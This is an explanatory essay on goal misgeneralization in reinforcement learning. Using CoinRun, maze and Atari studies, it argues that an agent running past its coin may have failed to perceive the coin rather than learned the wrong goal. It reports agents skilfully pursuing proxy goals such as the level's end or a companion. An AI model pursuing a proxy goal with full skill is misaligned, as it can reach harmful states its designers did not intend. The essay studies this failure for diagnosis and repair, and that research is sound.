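# When an agent fails to recognize an object and appears to pursue the wrong goal

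## Two explanations for an agent that passes its target

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and training adjusts it to bring those outcomes about more often. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from touching a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right-hand end of the level. When they then placed the agent in levels where the coin lay elsewhere, it jumped the chasms, avoided the saws and enemies, ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level, where there was nothing to collect.

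Two explanations fit this behaviour. The agent may have learned to pursue something other than the coin, such as the right-hand end of the level, so a coin in the middle does not affect where it goes. Or the agent may no longer register the coin. A network registers an object if its internal activity changes reliably with the object's presence or position, whether or not that activity affects its actions. If the agent has stopped registering the coin, the failure must be selective, because an agent that clears every obstacle must still register the obstacles. Both explanations can be true at once, since a network that gets full reward by running right gains little from tracking coins.

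Researchers have not always distinguished the two explanations. Langosco and colleagues introduce the wrong-goal failure with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which describes a failure of perception.

The difference between the two explanations matters for safety and for repair. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. An agent that moves well but fails to register one kind of object falls between the two, because it can do harm with full skill without steering towards it. A sharper image or more varied pictures of the coin may fix an agent that doesn't register the coin, but would do nothing for one that registers it and runs on.

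Perception errors can cause this kind of failure in current systems. *StopWatch* (2026) studies agents that must find an object of a named category and stop at it. Of its system's failures on one set of test episodes, 43% came from a wrong report about whether the object was in view, and another 26% came from underestimating the distance to a visible object. The system has a separate perception model, so the researchers could check what that model had reported when each run was decided. In the CoinRun agent, a single network turns pixels into actions, so an investigator has to use other means to establish what it registers.

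### An agent that learns from pixels

At each step of the game, the agent receives one 64-by-64-pixel colour image. The network receives this image as 12,288 numbers in three grids, one each for red, green and blue. None of the numbers is labelled "coin" or "saw". If the network learns to treat coins differently from their background, it does so because that helped it earn reward.

The network is convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid, called a channel, showing how strongly each part of the image matches a local pattern. Further layers apply filters to those grids. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the version in one of the maze experiments has 15 such layers and 3.5 million adjustable parameters. Because the same filter passes over every part of the image,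 one that responds to a coin in one place will generally respond to an identical coin elsewhere. The final layers, which turn the grids into a decision, can treat positions differently.

Two small parts sit on top of these shared layers. The policy gives a probability for each available action and so determines what the agent does. The critic outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate during training, the training algorithm (Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) makes that action more probable in similar images. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Later rewards count for slightly less, which favors reaching the coin quickly. Langosco and colleagues multiplied a reward by 0.999 for every step of delay, so a coin worth 10 counts as about 9.0 if the agent is 100 steps away from it and about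 6.1 at 500 steps.

The agent has no memory. Its network has no recurrent part to carry information from one step to the next, and it receives a single frame instead of a stack of recent ones. Its action probabilities therefore depend only on the current image, and the network retains nothing about a coin that has left the frame. This makes the agent easier to diagnose, because a researcher can take one frame, add or delete the coin, and compare the resulting probabilities.

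The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so it very probably learned to play the game, at least as the game stood in training, rather than simply memorizing its levels, which would be a third possible explanation. CoinRun and the mazes come from Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels, varying the layout, the backgrounds and the images used for objects. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels and needed as many as 10,000 to do about as well on new levels as on their training levels. In an earlier version of CoinRun, agents with the same type of network and 16,000 training levels solved about 98% of new levels.

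### Distribution shift and two ways to fail

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent encounters in training and those it encounters in testing. New levels alone are a mild shift, because the same generator produces them under the same rules. In the test where the agent passed the coin, the experimenters had changed one of those rules. They had also stopped all learning before the test, so the agent could not learn that a coin in the middle of a level still earns a reward.

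An agent can fail in more than one way after a distribution shift. In a capability failure, it loses the skills it had in training, for example by getting stuck or moving at random. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts skilfully but pursues something other than what training rewarded. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier called the first kind benign and the second malign.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a red companion visited the spheres correctly, and the agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers replaced the companion with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, despite collecting penalties. *Goal Misgeneralization*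 (2022), the research paper behind that account, compares this with a capability failure, in which the agent received its images upside down and got stuck.

In the same paper, a case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended goal in the test setting. An agent that cannot register a moved coin arguably fails that condition, so its run past the coin would be a capability failure, although a very narrow one. Langosco and colleagues' informal definition instead requires low reward, capable action and behaviour that appears to optimize a different reward. The same run meets all three requirements, whether or not the network registers the coin. The choice of definition therefore partly determines whether goal misgeneralization includes selective perceptual failures, in which the agent stops registering one kind of object but still perceives walls, obstacles and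 the rest of the scene.

The coin is the goal object of this experiment, the thing whose touch earned reward in training. The right-hand end of the level is a candidate proxy goal, a target that coincided with the goal object in training and comes apart from it in the test. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the idea exact. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, each written as a reward function, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

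$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level with its coin at the far end roughly fits this description, because an agent that reaches the end as fast as possible also gets the coin as fast as possible. A level with its coin on a ledge halfway along does not fit, because a policy can be ideal for reaching the end without ever touching the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe the shift from training to test with two proportions: the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training and the larger share $\beta$ in the test. They focus mainly on $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one. When $\alpha$ is zero, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward in training.

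Their main analysis assumes that the policy observes the full level, so the goal object's location is always available to it and the only question is how the policy uses that information. A network that works from a small image may not have that information. The formalism therefore captures the first explanation for why the agent passes the coin much better than the second.

### The three test environments

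*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and the coin lies at the far right, beyond chasms, saws and pacing enemies. A level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps. The picture stays centred on the character, so a distant coin comes into view only as the character approaches. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin lies next to the wall that closes off the level, then tested them on levels where it lies at a random spot that the character can reach.

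In the cheese maze, a mouse earns a reward of 10 for finding a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze, which ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. Procgen's original version puts the cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the top-right corner during training, then placed it anywhere in the maze for testing. They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a square region at the top right, and Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent trained with a 5×5 region. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner overlap at first, then split at a fork where the mouse must choose between them.

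The third environment is also a maze, but the goal object in training, a yellow diagonal line, appears at a random place, so the agent can't learn to find it by position. Backgrounds vary, and an episode stops after 500 steps if the agent has not reached the line. In the test, the yellow line is replaced by a red line, which has the same shape, and a yellow gem, which has nearly the same colour. Neither is the correct choice until someone specifies whether the designer meant "line" or "yellow thing". Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later built a simplified version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut one training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes and let them train more than a thousand agents.

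### Changes of appearance, position and rendering

Some of these tests change an object's appearance, meaning its colour, texture or shape. Others move the object without changing its appearance. Others change how the whole scene is rendered, through a new camera angle, different lighting, a lower resolution or a flipped image.

General accounts of distribution shift make related distinctions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates changes to the starting state, to the function that turns states into observations, to the dynamics and to the reward. For a self-driving car, a new city alters the starting state, fog or dusk alters the observations, and a slippery road alters the dynamics. Robotics research adds a distinction that helps more with diagnosis, based on whether the best action changes. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation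 Policies* (2025) calls a change visual if the initial images differ, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. Recolouring a coin without moving it is only a visual change, because the best action stays the same, while moving the coin is both visual and behavioural.

When an agent stops collecting a coin that has only changed colour, a proxy such as "go to the right-hand end" cannot be the reason, because going to the end would still collect the coin. The agent may have failed to recognize the coin, or colour may have been part of what it learned to pursue, and these two possibilities are hard to distinguish. When the coin is moved instead, either a recognition failure or a proxy goal could be the reason the agent misses it. The coin's own pixels may be unchanged, which is some evidence against a perceptual failure in a convolutional network, but its surroundings change. The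 training coin always had a wall beside it and the test coin usually does not, so a network that had learned to respond to the coin and wall together could miss the coin alone.

Experimenters can guard against some of these confusions. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tests robot arms and separates changes to an object's appearance, which preserve the underlying state and the goal, from changes that may require different movements, such as a new position. After each change, the researchers check that the object is still in the camera's view, has not fallen off its surface or collided with anything, and stands within 18 degrees of upright. These checks establish that the object is there to be seen, but not that the policy registers it.

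A change to the rendering affects the walls and obstacles as well as the goal object, so we would expect a general loss of skill, as with the upside-down images. Robot policies are still prone to this. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes current policies that learn from camera images as brittle when the viewpoint shifts. But a rendering change can also affect some objects more than others. The maze software draws each scene at 512×512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, which leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. At that size, a thin line inside one square may be lost even though long walls remain clear.

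## How a changed image can hide an object from an agent

Information about a small or oddly coloured object can be lost at any of four steps between the scene the game draws and the action the agent takes, even when information about walls and enemies is kept. The game shrinks the picture, the network's filters turn colours into responses, a dense layer combines the responses, and the policy turns the result into action probabilities.

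### Shrinking the frame

Shrinking an image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 leaves one pixel for every 8×8 block of the original. In a maze of 25×25 squares, each stretch of wall is about 20 pixels wide in the original, and a vertical line might be only 3 pixels wide. Whether that line stays visible depends on how the software shrinks the image.

Suppose the software keeps one column of pixels in every eight and discards the rest. A line 3 pixels wide survives only if it covers a kept column. If its position is random, it has a 3 in 8 chance of surviving, and otherwise it vanishes completely. A wall 20 pixels wide always covers at least two kept columns.

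If the software averages each block instead, the line fades. Let it be pure yellow, which is (255, 255, 0) in red, green and blue, on a grey background of (100, 100, 100). A line that falls inside one column of blocks covers three-eighths of each, so the red value of the new pixel is

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times 255+\tfrac{5}{8}\times 100\approx 158.$$

The line's contrast with its background drops from 155 in the full-size frame to 58 in the agent's image. If the line straddles two blocks, it produces two even fainter pixels. The middle of a wall keeps its full contrast.

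In the original colour-against-shape maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image made the line invisible in about half of the levels they sampled. No later layer can recover the line in those levels, because the shrunken image is the same with or without it.

Agents that play Atari games often don't see colour, because the usual preprocessing converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84×84 pixels. A common conversion formula gives red a weight of 0.299, so a pure red ball becomes grey level 76 out of 255 and would disappear against a background of the same grey.

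### Filters and colour

A filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it, and the network then sets negative results to zero. Suppose one filter scores colour as $s = 0.5R + 0.5G - B$. Yellow scores highly, since yellow on a screen is red plus green without blue. The filter compares the patch at its centre with the surroundings and subtracts a threshold:

$$\text{response}=\max(0,\; s_{\text{centre}}-s_{\text{surround}}-100).$$

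These weights are invented, but they show what a change of colour can do.

| Object | Background | Centre score | Surround score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (255, 255, 0) | Grey (100, 100, 100) | 255 | 0 | 155 |
| Red (255, 0, 0) | Grey (100, 100, 100) | 127.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Blue (0, 0, 255) | Grey (100, 100, 100) | −255 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow (255, 255, 0) | Sand (200, 170, 90) | 255 | 95 | 60 |
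| Yellow (255, 255, 0) | Ochre (230, 200, 40) | 255 | 175 | 0 |

In the last row, the object's own pixels are the same as in the first, but there is no longer a response. The faded line from the shrinking example also gives no response, because its score of about 96 is just below the threshold. A filter that detects the edges of walls by their brightness still works as before.

Training does not determine which colours a filter relies on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that a yellow line shows up in both the red and the green grids of numbers, so an agent can earn full reward by detecting it in either one. An agent that uses only the red grid can't tell a red line from a yellow one, and can't see a green line on a black background. The maze's background textures also contain more of some colours than others, which makes an object easier to detect in some grids than in others.

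### The dense layer and position

In the standard version of this network, three rounds of pooling each halve the width and height of the grids, reducing them from 64×64 to 8×8. Each of the 64 cells then holds 32 numbers, one per channel, for a total of 2,048. A dense layer connects each of these numbers to each of 256 units, using about 524,000 weights. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Impoola* that this layer holds 83.76% of the network's parameters.

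Unlike the filters, the dense layer has separate weights for every position. If one channel responds to coins, 256 weights read that channel in the top-right cell and a different 256 read it in the bottom-left cell. In training, the gradient that adjusts a weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=a_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $a_i$ is the activity that the weight reads and $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the unit it feeds. If the coin channel stays silent in some cell throughout training, $a_i$ is always zero there and the weight keeps its random starting value. When a test level puts a coin in that cell, the filter responds as usual, but the dense layer has never learned to use the response.

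Channels often respond to more than one thing, so the weights may also have learned to use them to detect something else. In one CoinRun agent, the feature that responded to coins also responded to a white square in the top-left corner of the frame, which showed that the character was running right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of that agent's frames, so later layers could treat the feature as a sign of a coin when it was active on the right side of the frame and as a sign of full speed when it was active on the left.

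Trumpp and colleagues measured how much a network's choice of action depends on where objects appear in the image. They used Bigfish, a Procgen game in which the player's fish eats smaller fish. They shifted the player and the other fish together across a fixed background and compared the network's action probabilities before and after. The distances between the fish didn't change, so the best action should mostly have stayed the same, but the standard network's probabilities changed substantially. They changed much less in a network that averaged each channel over all positions before the dense layer, so that an object counts about equally wherever it is. Across all 16 Procgen games, the largest network of this kind scored 17% higher in tests of generalization than the standard design, with 35% fewer parameters. Averaging does not entirely remove the effect of position, because filters behave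 differently at the edges of an image.

This weakness matters more for the cheese maze than for CoinRun. The maze image shows the whole maze in a fixed frame, and the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, so cheese placed elsewhere activates untrained connections. CoinRun's image follows the character, so a coin halfway along the level still enters from the right, as it did in training. Position dependence could explain why an agent does not turn back for a coin behind it, but it is a weaker explanation for why an agent runs past a coin ahead of it.

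### From a weaker response to a different action

An agent can pass an object that hasn't completely vanished. Suppose the agent is below a ledge with a coin on it and can either jump or run on. The network scores each action, and the difference between the scores sets the probabilities. Other features favour running by 1 point, while the coin filter adds 3 points to jumping at its full response of 155. Jumping therefore leads by 2 points, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%.

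When the coin is recoloured red, the response falls to 27.5. If the coin's contribution falls in proportion, it adds only 0.53 points. Running then scores 0.47 higher than jumping, and the probability of jumping drops to 38%. The scores that depend on walls and saws have not changed, so the agent keeps running as skilfully as before.

### Mistakes in a trained CoinRun agent

Researchers who examined a CoinRun agent frame by frame found perceptual errors. The agent had trained for about 2 billion steps and failed about 1 level in 200. They traced which features raised or lowered the critic's output, which in CoinRun is effectively the estimated chance of reaching the coin, slightly discounted for delay.

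At one point this estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to lie next to a wall, and the network responded to it as if it were a coin. At another point the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's character, coloured grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the feature for buzzsaws. A real buzzsaw in the same frame had less effect.

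Both errors were too brief to change the agent's behaviour. In both, the coin feature activated where there was no coin, whereas an agent that runs past its coin would have to miss a real one. The errors are still indirect evidence that misses can happen. If a yellow-brown curve beside a wall is enough to activate the coin feature, the network probably relies on small patterns of colour and their surroundings, and it might miss a real coin that lacks them.

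A hidden hazard did more damage. While the character was in mid-air, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and covered it. The network had no memory of the saw, and by the time it reappeared, the character had moved too far right to avoid it. The saw's pixels had been missing from the frame, so the network had not misread the image.

The same researchers also edited the network to make it partly blind to buzzsaws without measurably harming its other skills, so it is at least possible for an agent of this kind to fail to perceive only certain objects.

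### Losing the whole scene or losing one object

Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with CoinRun frames whose contrast they had changed. The filter example suggests why this change is so destructive. Cutting the contrast to a fifth moves every pixel towards the same middle value, so the difference between the yellow object and its grey background falls from 255 to 51, which is below the threshold. Filters for walls, saws and chasms also respond more weakly. An agent that can no longer detect a chasm falls into it, which does not look like the skilful pursuit of a different goal.

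A selective failure is much harder to tell from a wrong goal, and a result in Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, makes the reason exact. They prove that for an agent without memory, changing how the game draws its states has the same effect on behaviour as leaving the drawing alone and changing the policy. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $o$ an image, and $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ the probability that drawing style $\xi$ turns that state into that image. The agent then behaves as if it followed the policy

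$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s).$$

If two states differ only in whether a coin lies on a ledge, and the drawing style gives both the same image, the formula gives every action the same probability in both states. An agent that registers the coin but gives it no weight in its decisions also acts the same way in both, and its actions can be identical to those of an agent that cannot see the coin.

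When an agent fails to recognize only some objects, whether its skills stay intact depends on what it uses those objects for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, the paper's PPO agent scored 391 in the normal game, 413 when all the blocks were recoloured red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were recoloured red. The agent received grey images, so it saw the new colours only as changes in brightness.

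Only two small objects had changed, but the result looks like a general loss of skill because an agent can't play Breakout without tracking the ball. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent needs the coin for reward but not to run, jump or stay alive, so it can stop recognizing the coin and still play well.

The Breakout collapse seems to come from perception. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that received plain white boxes in place of the objects, with the background removed. These agents scored 259 in normal Breakout and 256 after the recolouring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern more widely. Such agents mostly kept their scores when colours changed, but remained vulnerable to changes in the rules of the game. The boxes only help if the program that draws them can still find the recoloured objects.

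### How much agents lose when only appearance changes

Researchers have known for years that agents trained on pixels can fail when the image changes. One older test trains an agent to control a simulated body against a plain background, then replaces the background with moving video. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports results on the hard version of this test, where the maximum score is 1,000. DrQ, a 2020 method that trains on slightly shifted copies of each image, scored 168 on a pole-balancing task and 54 on a spinning task. The best methods in the comparison scored 845 and 910, so agents can now perform well despite a video background, although no single method was best on every task.

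Many older benchmarks changed several things at once, such as the layout, the lighting and the objects, so researchers could not tell from a low score which change had caused it. Two studies from 2026 change one thing at a time.

Cherepanov and colleagues built a platform game in which the agent earns reward for moving right. Like the CoinRun agent, their agent used PPO and chose each action from a single frame. They trained it with one appearance of the game and tested it with another, using 34 pairs of appearances and 10 training runs for each pair.

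| Change in appearance | Success in training setting | Success after change | Loss of distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30.5% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 20.8% |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4.0% |

The last column does not clearly show that skilled movement survives a perceptual failure. The game has no goal object, and success means travelling 490 units when an ideal run covers about 500, so a small loss of distance can turn a success into a failure. A fixed policy of pressing right and jump succeeds 59% of the time without using the image, so progress to the right is poor evidence that an agent still perceives the scene. The figures also use each training run's best result, so typical losses may be larger.

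Agents kept more of their success on new backgrounds when their training images were more varied. Those trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success when the background became purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8% on the same test. Training on only one background does not push a network toward filters that work on others.

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of agents losing a goal object. The agents searched simulated houses for a named kind of object, such as a bed. The researchers trained separate agents in each of five houses, then changed one feature of the house while keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same. An agent succeeded if it came within 1.5 metres of the object with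 the object in view.

A PPO agent that had learned its vision from scratch succeeded 94% of the time in its training house. When the researchers replaced only the goal object with a different model of the same kind, success fell to 58%, although the swap shifted the overall distribution of colours by only about one level on a scale of 0 to 255. New lighting shifted it by about five levels, yet the agent still succeeded 95% of the time. New wall, floor and ceiling materials altered far more of the picture than the swap but reduced success by about as much, to 59%. The size of a change across the whole image is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will lose its target.

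The goal object stayed in the same place in each house throughout training and testing, so using location as a proxy for the goal cannot explain the lost successes. The same is true when a coin changes only its colour. The agent could have failed to recognize the object, or it could have learned to prefer the old object's appearance. Some of the remaining 58% may also be luck, since an agent counts as successful if it wanders near the object while facing it.

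Agents that used a pretrained image network, or that learned to predict what would happen next, did better after the swap, keeping at least 82% success. Varying the colours and brightness of the training images helped less, and that agent's success fell to 78%. Srivastava and colleagues also found that the loss from combined changes did not equal the sum of the separate losses. For the PPO agent, the losses from five single changes added up to 94 percentage points, but the loss from making all the changes together was 64. For one of the predictive agents, the combined loss was larger than the sum, at 45 points compared with 34.

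*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a claim of robustness should name the specific changes tested. Results like these support that rule, because an agent that passes a lighting test may still fail to recognize its goal object when someone replaces the bed.

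## Why skilled navigation does not identify the goal

An observer who watches the CoinRun agent jump chasms, dodge saws, and take an efficient route will probably infer that it perceives the level well and therefore must have seen the coin. Since the agent ran past the coin, the observer would then conclude that its goal must be the place where it ended up.

Dodging a saw shows only that the network detects saws, and it may still fail to detect coins. When researchers edited a CoinRun network to be partly blind to buzzsaws, it kept its other skills, so detecting one kind of object does not guarantee detecting another.

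Abdel Sadek and colleagues use similar reasoning in their published research. They scored their agents on both the true goal and the proxy goal. From the proxy scores, they concluded that the agents were still capable enough to pursue the proxy, and they counted this as goal misgeneralization. In one of their environments, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels that distinguished the two goals had at most three reachable chests, so they treated holding more than three keys as a sign that the mouse gave too much priority to keys. But a mouse that often failed to recognize chests would also end up with spare keys.

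*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) divides a navigation agent's competence into perception, memory, planning and decision, checks each separately, and traces every failed run to one of the four. The CoinRun case requires dividing perception further, because an agent can recognize saws but not coins.

### Agents and devices

The formal version of Langosco and colleagues' informal definition of goal misgeneralization builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper compares two explanations for the path a system takes, that the system is a device or that it is an agent. A device reacts to its input by a fixed rule, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent has a goal and mostly takes the actions that best serve it. Starting from even odds, the paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

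Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a small grid with four balloons. One treated it as a device following a reactive rule, and the other as an agent pursuing a goal. They measured fit by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5. When it went straight to a balloon, the scores were 18.2 and 11.3. When it followed the walls, they were 20.1 and 45.6, so a simple reactive rule explained that path far better, even though an onlooker might have said the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

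Langosco and colleagues write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $R$ for a possible goal (expressed as a reward function), $d$ for a possible device, and $\eta$ for the prior probability of each. They then define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

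A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. The observer infers which goal it pursues by computing a posterior, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

They checked the definition on a 20×20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal prior probability. The model agent took a best step towards its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a different step otherwise, and they averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$. The model device responded only to the kind of square in front of it. They scripted the paths instead of training a network to produce them.

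| Scripted path | Agent fit (−log) | Device fit (−log) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless the path meets the old route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

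In the misgeneralizing case the gap is 15.9, so the path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. In the capability failure, the device mixture fits slightly better. The method therefore separates purposeful movement from aimless movement, as intended.

Skilled navigation doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or failed to recognize an object. The misgeneralizing paths were the shortest routes to the old location. A program that ignored the moved goal would take those paths and score 14.1, and so would a program that looked for the goal, failed to detect it and went to the old location.

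The reason is that, in the grid experiment, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ depends on the agent's position and a goal square, but not on what the agent perceives. The hypothesis that the agent pursues the object can therefore only mean that it goes to the square where the object really is. A path to the old square counts as strong evidence against this hypothesis, even if the agent would have gone to the object had it registered it. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment, but their agent mixture sums only over goals, and in their experiments the agent knows the map.

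Other likelihoods bring other assumptions. Langosco and colleagues mention one in which $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability of getting $\tau$ from an agent trained to maximize $R$, though they consider it intractable to compute. If that training took place on the original CoinRun levels, an agent rewarded for coins would be likely to run past a moved coin, because such training did produce that behaviour. The posterior would then favour the right-hand end less clearly.

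Nobody has computed the two mixtures for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes too large. The result would also depend on which devices the observer allowed. "Run right and jump when something is in the way" is close to a reactive rule, much like the wall-following triangle's. But a purely reactive system can still be easiest to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues cite AlphaGo's policy network, which plays strong Go without searching ahead, and whose weights are much harder to describe than the goal of winning.

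### Adding what the agent perceives

To fix the inference, the observer has to treat both the goal $g$ and the place $b$ where the agent acts as if the coin is as unknowns. Researchers usually call $b$ a belief, but for a network without memory, the word means only that the agent acts as if the coin is there.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how to infer an agent's goals and beliefs together. The probability of each action, $P(a_t\mid b_{t-1},g)$, depends on the agent's belief $b_{t-1}$ and goal $g$, so the true state of the world affects the action only through the belief. If the observer assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, the state $s_{t-1}$ replaces the belief, giving $P(a_t\mid s_{t-1},g)$. An observer who can see the state then has only the goal left to infer. Someone watching the agent in CoinRun sees the whole scene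 and assumes, without noticing, that the agent knows it perfectly too.

Suppose instead that the agent perceives everything except, possibly, the coin. Let $x_t$ stand for the rest of the scene at step $t$, including the character's position, the walls and the hazards. Let $m(g,b)$ be the place the agent heads for. The likelihood of a trajectory is then

$$P(\tau\mid g,b)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi\big(a_t\mid x_t,\,m(g,b)\big).$$

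If the goal is the right-hand end $E$, the agent heads for $E$ whatever it registers about the coin. If the goal is the coin, the agent heads for $b$. Now take an agent that pursues coins, does not register the moved one, and heads where coins used to be. For this agent $b=E$, so it also heads for $E$, and every factor in the two products is the same:

$$\frac{P(\tau\mid g=\text{end})}{P(\tau\mid g=\text{coin},\,b=E)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t,E)}{\pi(a_t\mid x_t,E)}=1.$$

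Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, which is 1, so the odds stay the same. The agent's skill doesn't change this, because each time it dodges a saw, both likelihoods are multiplied by the same number. Watching more runs of the same kind doesn't help either.

An invented example shows how the observer can still feel that evidence is accumulating. In each of ten levels, the agent passes below a ledge with a coin on it and must either jump up or run on. It takes the right action for reaching its destination 90% of the time, wherever that destination is. It runs on in all ten levels.

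| Explanation | Prior | Chance of running on, per level | Posterior after ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the end | 30% | 0.9 | 75% |
| Pursues the coin but does not register it, heads for the end | 10% | 0.9 | 25% |
| Pursues the coin and registers it | 60% | 0.1 | almost 0 |

Confidence that the agent pursues the end has risen from 30% to 75%. All of the increase comes from ruling out the possibility that the agent registers the coin and pursues it. The test did not change the odds between the two remaining explanations, which are still three to one. An observer who had never considered that the agent might miss the coin would now be almost certain that it pursues the end.

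The equality holds only if an agent that misses the coin heads for the end, and one might ask why it wouldn't wander about instead. In CoinRun there is a good answer. The picture follows the character, so for most of a training level the coin was out of view, and training rewarded running right in those frames. Even a perfect coin-seeker needs this habit to reach the coin at all. If the network fails to register a coin on a ledge, the frame is to it like any other frame without a coin, and it keeps running. (Whether such a habit is already a wrong goal is a separate question.)

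The cheese maze offers less support for the explanation that the agent failed to recognize the object. Its picture shows the whole maze, so the cheese was nearly always visible in training. A mouse that failed to recognize the cheese would be in an unfamiliar situation, and would less obviously head for the top-right corner. Observers should therefore start with different priors for the two environments.

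Trained agents can head for the place where an object used to be. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes agents in a maze that had to reach a marked square before collecting their preferred object out of four. When an agent stepped on the square, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. If the swap happened outside the agent's field of view, its next action was the same as if nothing had moved. An observer who knew about the swap and assumed the agent did too would have inferred the wrong preference. These agents had memory and corrected their course later. A similar explanation of the CoinRun agent's behavior would require it to miss a coin that is visible on screen.

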